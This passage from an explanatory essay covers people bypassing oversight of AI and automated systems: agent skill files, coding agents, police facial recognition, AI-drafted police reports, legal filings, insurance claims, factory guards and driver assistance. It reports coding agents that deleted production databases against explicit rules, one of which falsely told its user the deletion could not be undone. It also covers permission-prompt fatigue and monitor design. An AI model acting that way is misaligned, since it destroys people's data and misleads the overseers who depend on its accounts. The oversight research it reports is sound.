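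The 5.8% figure is probably too low. On a test set, the software found 61% of the loosening lines among the candidates, and 70% of the lines it flagged were correct. The phrase patterns used to select candidates may also have missed about two-thirds of all loosening lines, although that estimate is very uncertain. More importantly, the study measured the instructions in the files and did not run any agents. Some agents may still ask for approval, because the model doesn't follow the line or because the harness requires it.

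People who adopt a skill rarely change its oversight instructions. When Sanko and Tian compared edited copies with their originals, 93.4% had left these instructions unchanged. One author's preference can therefore reach thousands of users, some of whom may never have opened the file. Those users did not deliberately remove supervision and do not know which safeguards are missing, so a warning when they install the skill might help them. Existing security scanners give little warning. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of the lines that loosen oversight, and it often flagged lines that tighten oversight by mistake.

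### Two deleted databases

In two of the best-known cases of an agent destroying a company's data, the user had given explicit rules and the agent broke them. News stories about such incidents usually blame either a reckless user or a disobedient machine.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building a front end for a database of business contacts. He used Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had already complained of unrequested changes and made-up data, but he still sounded positive at the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that when he came back to the project, the agent had erased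 the live database. It held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Screenshots he shared show the agent acknowledging a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). After deleting the production database, the agent wrongly told him that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also covered database changes. Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should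 never be possible.

Lemkin had asked for more supervision than the product enforced, so this was a case of misunderstanding rather than of a user removing supervision. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. Lemkin may have believed that he had locked the database, when he had only asked the agent to leave it alone. A permission prompt enforced by the harness would have given him the check he may have thought he had.

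The other case is harder to classify. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a mismatch in its login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane says he had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed the holder to delete anything.

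The volume held the live database. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive later helped to restore data, so the permanent loss was probably smaller than it first seemed.

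Crane had not asked for the deletion, and the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The list is better evidence of what the rules were than of why the agent broke them, because a language model can write a convincing account of its reasons even if the account is false.

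The agent certainly broke its instructions, but Crane doesn't say in his post whether the user had turned off Cursor's approval step for running commands. He doesn't mention a prompt or anyone approving one, which suggests that the command ran automatically, but he may not have thought the setting worth mentioning. He mostly criticizes Cursor's advertised guardrails and Railway's tokens and backups. Even with approval on, the agent may have been able to find the token without asking, since Zhong and colleagues list Cursor's built-in file tools as needing no approval inside or outside the project folder.

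If the agent had asked for approval, Crane could have seen from the command that it would delete a volume, and stopped it. But the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a reviewer who made the same guess might have approved the command.

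## Professionals who skip the required review

When police officers, lawyers and doctors use AI, often the only safeguard is a rule that a qualified person must check the output, with no camera or permission prompt to enforce it. They can break that rule by doing nothing, and other people may not notice until the output proves wrong.

### Arrests on a facial recognition match

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces. The software returns a list of people who look similar, and the culprit may not be among them. Many departments therefore tell officers to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. In St. Louis, the policy describes the results as "nonscientific" and warns officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision, according to the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). The software's user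 manual also calls for a high-quality image.

The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

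Fifteen of 23 departments is 65%, but the share among all 40 could be from 38% to 80%, depending on what the other 17 did. The count also doesn't show what share of arrests had no other evidence behind them, because a department with one such arrest counts the same as one with fifty. Some of the people arrested were probably guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests of this kind. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published.

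Police mistakenly arrested Christopher Gatlin for a December 2020 attack in which two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months after the attack, a detective ran a blurry image of one attacker in a hood and surgical mask through facial recognition software, which returned several names, including Gatlin's. Detectives then showed six photos to the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. The guard first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap.

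Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges the next month.

A witness had also picked Gatlin from a lineup, but that would have been weak evidence even without the prompting. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may select someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart. The St. Louis database held more than 250,000 mug shots. If one person in 10,000 looked enough like the attacker to fool a witness, the database would contain about 25 such people, and the software is designed to find them. A witness who picks one of them has mostly confirmed the resemblance. An alibi or a fingerprint is a better check because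 it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

New York police made a similar mistake in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams after a woman reported that a man had exposed himself to her. Facial recognition software had suggested Williams from a grainy video, and the woman then picked his photo from a lineup. The New York Times reported that Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described (*How the N.Y.P.D.'s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man in Jail*, 2025). Prosecutors later dropped the case.

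Expert review of the match has the same weakness as a lineup. In an earlier Detroit case, a trained examiner wrongly chose a man from hundreds of candidates and later described in detail how his lips and facial hair matched the thief's. Detroit paid the man $300,000 and agreed that officers would collect independent evidence before seeking an arrest warrant.

Checking independent evidence can also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with the software. In July 2024 Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 check. The software had correctly recognised him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 check. According to his lawyer, the police never checked the time of the transaction.

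The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. A later list from the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, has at least 14. Police rarely disclose using the technology, so the true number is unknown. The list can grow because reporters find old cases as well as new ones.

It is often unclear whether the officers deliberately skipped the check. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Whoever wrote that may have believed that nothing was left to check, which would be overreliance. An officer who knew the policy and went ahead anyway would have removed the supervision deliberately, but the arrest record would look much the same.

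### Police reports drafted by AI

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. Axon advertises "Required Human Review and Sign-Off" as a feature. The draft contains blanks that the officer must deal with before submitting it. The officer must also sign a statement, which by default says the officer is willing to testify to the report's accuracy.

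Police agencies control most of the other safeguards, as Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains:

| Safeguard | Default | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Block on drafts for felonies and incidents with an arrest | On | Lift it |
| Signed statement that the officer reviewed the report | On | Reword it |
| Absurd errors planted in the draft | Optional | Turn them on |
| Minimum share of words the officer must change | Optional | Set it from 10% to 40%, as a requirement or a recommendation |
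| Storage of the original draft | Off | Turn it on |

The planted errors include a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Officers must remove these errors before they can submit the report. This forces them to look at the text, but they can find the planted errors without noticing that the draft has attributed a remark to the wrong person. Even so, some agencies apparently find the feature annoying. The ACLU (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as admitting to "not-great feedback" about it.

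The minimum-change rule is a proxy for attention, as is the pull of a hand on a steering wheel. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the threshold without correcting anything. An officer who carefully reads an accurate draft may have to make pointless edits.

Axon expects some officers to try to get around the blocks. The guide says administrators can use the activity log to see when an officer is refused a draft, changes the type of incident and then gets one. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records from police agencies. It reported that Axon had told one department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

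Three known bypasses are little evidence of how often officers sign reports without reading them. To measure that, someone would have to compare the AI's drafts with the finished reports, but Draft One did not keep the drafts at the time. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. EFF, which opposes AI-written police reports, describes the design as a deliberate way to avoid accountability, and the manager's explanation supports much of that criticism.

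Agencies also differed in whether they could identify the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure at the end of each one, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and could not produce a list. EFF found in emails from police in Frederick, Colorado, that they could isolate the reports until they turned off the automatic disclosure. Palm Beach County also limited Draft One to incidents without a criminal charge, where an unnoticed error should usually do less damage.

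Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept police narratives written with AI. Utah passed a law requiring AI-written reports to carry a disclaimer and officers to certify that they checked them. California went further and requires departments to keep the first draft, according to EFF. Axon has since added the option to store drafts, citing new legislation. Agencies that turn it on can now check whether officers correct what the AI writes, although an officer may leave a draft unchanged because it was accurate.

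### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before they had AI. A US lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whichever tool or assistant did the research. Language models sometimes invent court cases with realistic names and citations, and a lawyer who doesn't look them up may present them to a judge as real.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The count excludes invented citations that no court noticed or discussed, and Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the total number of fake citations is larger.

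Many of the cases don't involve professionals. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

The quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem. The fourth-quarter figure is incomplete, partly because older decisions keep turning up. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than it lists for the whole quarter. Despite the decline within 2026, entries for American lawyers rose from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026.

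If Charlotin is right about the cause, lawyers may be skipping the check as often as before and getting caught less. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. A judge can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to discover that a brief has misdescribed it. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and a series of other violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal court had found that the brief that cited them also misrepresented seven other cases.

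In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each of them $2,500 over invented cases in an immigration appeal. The lawyers blamed typing and copying mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without authorisation and that they themselves had not checked the citations before filing, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The severity of the sanction mainly reflects their conduct after the filing, since the court said it might have imposed a lighter penalty if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief.

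These lawyers may not have known there was any AI to supervise. They still skipped a check they owed the court, but their conduct differs from that of a driver who fits a weight to a steering wheel. The choice to skip review is clearer in *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, which another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, decided in March 2026. A lawyer filed legal research from someone who was not a lawyer without verifying it. After learning that it was full of inaccuracies, he still didn't read the cases or check that they existed, and he filed a second brief that called the mistakes "immaterial". The first failure could have been carelessness, but by the second brief he knew the research was unreliable and chose not to check it. Bloomberg Law's *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case* (2026) reports that the court reprimanded him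 in a split decision.

A lawyer may not start checking citations even after making a promise to a court. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again. According to Scientific American, a justice noted that the lawyer followed this promise with "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

### Clinical drafts sent unchanged

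Some health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians are supposed to read and correct each draft before sending it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested this check in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 patient messages and AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

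The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. The catch rate c in the earlier formula was therefore about one-third, so removing these doctors would have raised the number of errors reaching patients by about half.

Comparing the two error figures helps separate inattention from deliberate removal. If doctors missed two-thirds of the errors but sent only about 40% of the flawed drafts unedited, then in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft but left the error in. Those doctors reviewed the draft, but not well enough. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have read and believed it or may never have read it.

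So the study is evidence that doctors reviewed unreliably, not that they decided to stop reviewing. Its percentages are also rough because it included only 20 doctors and four errors. The simulation could have biased the result in either direction, because the doctors knew that no real patient would suffer but also that researchers would examine their replies.

### Review in name only

A reviewer who wants to do the job properly may not have the time. An employer can require a qualified person to sign off on every decision but assign so many that nobody could examine them all. The reviewer then approves cases without reading them, as a programmer with approval fatigue might, but here the employer has removed the supervision.

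The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the tests and procedures on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the combination was not on the system's approved list, a company doctor could sign the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the system for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

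Doctors need 100 hours to process 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, but would need 5,000 hours at one minute each. No individual doctor could have made up the difference by being more conscientious.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, they did not deny anyone care. The second point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

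PxDx was much simpler than a language model, and for some claims a doctor's judgment may have added little to a comparison of codes. If so, Cigna could have defended the automation with evidence of how often the denials were right, but it could not also count 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time as a medical review.

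## Why users remove supervision, and what it was worth

Supervising an AI system takes effort every time, but it helps only when the system is about to do harm. Suppose a programmer gets 100 permission prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one, and that one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. Reading them all takes about 17 minutes a day, or nearly three hours for each dangerous command. A programmer who approves every prompt unread still has a 90% chance of approving no dangerous commands on a given day.

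Those days would have been just as uneventful for someone who read every prompt, but they feel like evidence that reading the prompts is a waste of time. Three hours of effort is worthwhile if it saves a live database, but not if it only saves a scratch file. The person supervising may also not be the one who benefits. The San Antonio crash killed someone in another car, and the loss of PocketOS's database affected its clients' customers.

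### Guards on factory machines

Factory workers were bypassing safeguards long before coding agents existed. Many machines have a guard, such as a door with a switch, called an interlock, that stops the machine when the door opens. Unlike a human supervisor, a guard works without anyone's attention, but workers get rid of it for similar reasons, even though it protects their own hands.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 German workplace safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, they found that protective devices were permanently or temporarily defeated on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION reports the figure as 37% of protective devices, which is a different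 quantity because one machine can have several.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, produced a lower figure. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists, answered between 2020 and 2022. Their estimates varied widely, but on average they estimated that workers defeated guards on 27.2% of machines (17.2% only for particular tasks and 10% permanently). DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so the fall from 37% may partly reflect who answered. Still, 57.3% thought that defeat had become rarer over the previous ten years, and only 18.5% thought it had become more common.

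The reasons were mostly practical. When asked which jobs most often led workers to bypass a guard, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% named setting up the machine and 51.1% named repair and maintenance. Workers doing these jobs usually need to watch the machine move. DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* reports that on some machines, maintenance was impossible until someone bypassed the guard.

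Workers also seem to defeat safeguards less often when the safeguards bother them less. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, while 14.9% said this of devices such as light curtains, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV explains that workers usually find these devices less disruptive. That is probably part of the reason, though some of them may also be harder to defeat.

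Half the respondents (50.8%) could recall a case in which a supervisor knew that someone had defeated a guard. Respondents put the share of affected machines at 33% in companies where managers had tolerated this at least occasionally, compared with 22.9% where managers had not. Those who reported tolerance were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by a defeated guard (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance plausibly leads to accidents, but the survey can't establish that. Some respondents were outside specialists, and someone who looks after many companies has had more chances to hear of both a tolerant manager and an accident.

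About one in five respondents (21.3%) said that a manufacturer's own staff had defeated a guard while installing or servicing a machine, and in several cases these staff had given workers tips on how to do it.

### Measuring the temptation

If workers defeat guards because the guards get in the way, a designer can check for that before anyone is hurt. DGUV's research institute developed a method for doing this, which is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks. A 2021 draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) had a whole clause on reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks.

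DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web application, takes the assessor through the method. The assessor, who should know the machine well, lists its operating modes, its guards and every task people do inside the guarded area. For each guard and task, the assessor then lists what a worker would gain by defeating the guard, such as faster production or a better view. Even a very small gain counts as an incentive. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) describes an additional, stricter test. If the operating mode doesn't permit the task, or a worker can't do it with the guard in place, the machine is unsafe, however small the gain.

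DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, classes the defeat of an obstructive guard as foreseeable misuse that the manufacturer should have considered in the design. It recommends involving operators in the risk assessment, and warns that workers may defeat a guard even if they gain little, when doing so is quick and easy.

The same questions suit AI products:

| Task | What the user gains by removing supervision | Can the user do the task with supervision in place? |
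|---|---|---|
| Overnight coding job | Finished work by morning | No, the agent stops at the first prompt |
| Ordinary coding session | Fewer interruptions | Yes, but more slowly |
| Long highway drive | Sleep, or time to answer email | The drive yes, the sleep and email no |

By the standard's logic, an agent that offers nothing between constant prompts and bypass mode has a design fault, because people have a legitimate reason to run long jobs unattended. The driver's case is harder because the driver gains the freedom not to pay attention, which no carmaker can offer in a car that depends on an attentive driver. Carmakers can make supervision less irritating, but some temptation to remove it will remain until the car no longer needs supervising.

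### What drivers and programmers do

In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed regular users of partial driving automation. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. All three systems require the driver to watch the road, so the gap must come from something else, such as how the systems work, how the companies sell them or who buys them.

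One possible reason is how the systems respond to steering. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop keeping the car in its lane when the driver moves the wheel, while ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise stay on, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Drivers using Super Cruise or Autopilot therefore lose the feature when they make the small corrections a supervisor is supposed to make. Owners of these two systems were also the most comfortable in 2022, but a comparison of three products that differ in many other ways is weak evidence.

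Observing drivers gives better evidence than asking them. IIHS and MIT's AgeLab observed drivers for a month and found that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* also reports that many Autopilot users quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if a car trains people to think attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do". These drivers did not need a defeat device because they had learned how little input the system required.

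Programmers describe a similar decline. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so some apparently consider themselves attentive without reading each request carefully. One interviewee was quite concerned at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything.

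*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that programmers approve requests carelessly because they don't know the risks. In its survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none.

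Knowing about accidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and tire of more prompts, although the difference between people who knew about accidents and those who didn't remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems, which could injure someone if they failed, also reported approving actions unread more often than other developers did. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

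All of this is self-reported, and online surveys of programmers now attract many unusable responses. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones. Their sample is useful for comparing groups of developers, but less useful for estimating how many developers in general approve actions without reading them.

### Approval fatigue

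Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do. The 3% that users reject may be mostly harmless commands that they found unnecessary or wrong.

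The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that the same people are clearly willing to say no. A plan is in ordinary language and comes up once per job, and rejecting a bad one immediately benefits the user, who would otherwise get the wrong result. A prompt to run a command comes up dozens of times and usually concerns an intermediate step. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also cared more about getting what they asked for. Among them, 65% gave the agent misunderstanding the task as a reason for stepping in, while 34% gave a risky or destructive command. But part of the gap between plans and commands may be that plans deserve rejection more often.

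Approval fatigue has at least two causes that call for different remedies. A person may be tired from answering too many prompts, in which case a break or fewer prompts would help. Or the person may have learned from hundreds of harmless prompts to expect the next one to be harmless too. A well-rested reviewer can expect this just as strongly, so cutting the harmless prompts helps more than a break.

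Supervising agents is a real burden. Zhong and colleagues describe users who know the risk of automatic approval but turn it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Supervision therefore takes up some of the effort that people adopted agents to save.

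### Why more prompts can mean less safety

It seems obvious that asking a human about more actions makes a system safer, or at least no less safe. That would be true if the human read the 200th prompt as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs out. The reviewer's reliability r is the probability of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on n, the number of prompts so far:

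r(n) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, n − K))

K is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts they can handle before their attention starts to slip. After that, reliability falls by s with each prompt until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

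A second component, the guard, decides which actions the reviewer sees. It gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold run and sends the rest to the reviewer. A dangerous action can therefore slip through in two ways: the guard may not flag it, or a tired reviewer may approve it. If g is the probability that the guard flags a dangerous action and r̄ is the reviewer's average reliability when one arrives, the share of dangerous actions caught is:

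c = g × r̄

Lowering the guard's threshold makes it flag more actions, which raises g but lowers r̄, because the reviewer sees more prompts. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the guard flags everything, g is 1, but the reviewer's average reliability over 100 prompts is only about 56%, so the reviewer catches the dangerous action about 56% of the time.

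Now suppose that the guard flags only the 25 actions it rates riskiest. The reviewer never gets tired, so they catch the dangerous action whenever the guard flags it. If the guard flags it 90% of the time, cutting three-quarters of the prompts makes the system much safer. If the guard flags it only half the time, the system is slightly less safe than when the reviewer is asked about every action. In this example, fewer prompts are safer only if the guard flags the dangerous action more than 56% of the time. A guard that picked 25 actions at random would flag it 25% of the time.

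Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, with a language model scoring the ones that simple rules couldn't settle. In each case the best policy was to ask about most actions but not all of them:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about everything |
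|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The failure rates are high partly because the test was deliberately difficult. Two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, and many were ambiguous or disguised.

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard flagged 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard flagged 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions.

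No humans took part in this work. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that too many prompts reduce safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model is useful because it shows that a designer would need to measure how good the guard is, how reliable a fresh reviewer is and how quickly that reliability declines. It also suggests why isolating the agent can help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That would reduce 100 prompts to 16, which is within the capacity of two of Turan's three reviewers, but it only makes the system safer if the sandbox contains the actions that nobody reviews.

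### What 1,053 testers caught

The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands people stop, so measuring that requires giving reviewers a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

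The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance alone would shift that by only about two percentage points either way. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. For every 10,000 commands like these:

| Who checks | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 |
| The human testers | About 8,640 |
| Automated review | About 1,100 |
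| Both, if either can block | About 1,040 |

The last row follows from the overlap between what the testers and automated review stopped. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that automated review missed, or about 5%. These testers were therefore worse overall than automated review and also of little use as a backup to it.

Anthropic's testers also got worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's model predicts a decline too, but it assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20%, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught even at the start. If the early figure is typical, preventing fatigue would raise the catch rate only to about 17%, so reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough.

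The decline is less certain than the low starting point. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

The 13.6% may not hold for every programmer. Anthropic designed the study and had an interest in the result, because automated review also lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a programmer working on a company's live system. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the test commands were clearly dangerous, while dangerous commands in real work are often harder to recognise.

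A reviewer also has to let safe commands through, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command and still be useless. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include how often the humans and the automated review each blocked a safe command, so it can't show which was the better judge overall.

Anthropic offers a second comparison, from real programmers working on real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. Among sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But the programmers had chosen their own settings. Anthropic recommends that users personally review actions in high-stakes changes to live systems, so anyone who follows that advice will do the most dangerous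 work with manual approval on. That could account for some of the gap, or perhaps all of it.

### When people catch more

Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

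At that catch rate, removing the human would let through about 2.5 times as many unwanted actions, compared with only about 1.16 times as many for Anthropic's testers.

The two experiments differ in almost everything that should affect attention. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts rather than dozens. The prompts were in plain language, and more than a third described something the assistant shouldn't have done, which gave participants a reason to keep looking. The actions were also milder. About 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers might appreciate, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was away. Some of the approvals were probably sensible choices rather than lapses in attention.

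Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask, and people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People in all the groups reported feeling in control. Being asked seems to provide much of that feeling, however they answer.

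The human catch rate therefore depends on the conditions. Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 14% are both plausible for their own conditions, and a long coding session full of routine commands looks more like the conditions behind Anthropic's figure.

### Crash rates measure something else

The natural test for cars is whether partial driving automation reduces crashes. That would show whether the combination of car and driver works, but not what the driver contributes.

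Suppose people driving without the system have 100 crashes over some distance. With the system on, attentive drivers have 70 over the same distance, because the car and the driver each catch some of the other's mistakes, while inattentive drivers have 170. If drivers are inattentive for 30% of the distance, the average is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 170 = 100. A study comparing cars with and without the system would find no difference and might conclude that the system has no effect. But in these invented numbers, the system lowers crashes from 100 to 70 when drivers are attentive and raises them to 170 when they aren't, so an attentive driver prevents 100 of the 170 crashes that an inattentive one would have.

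Comparisons of real crash rates also have to account for where people use the system. Drivers turn it on mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a low crash rate with the system on may be due to the road rather than the system.

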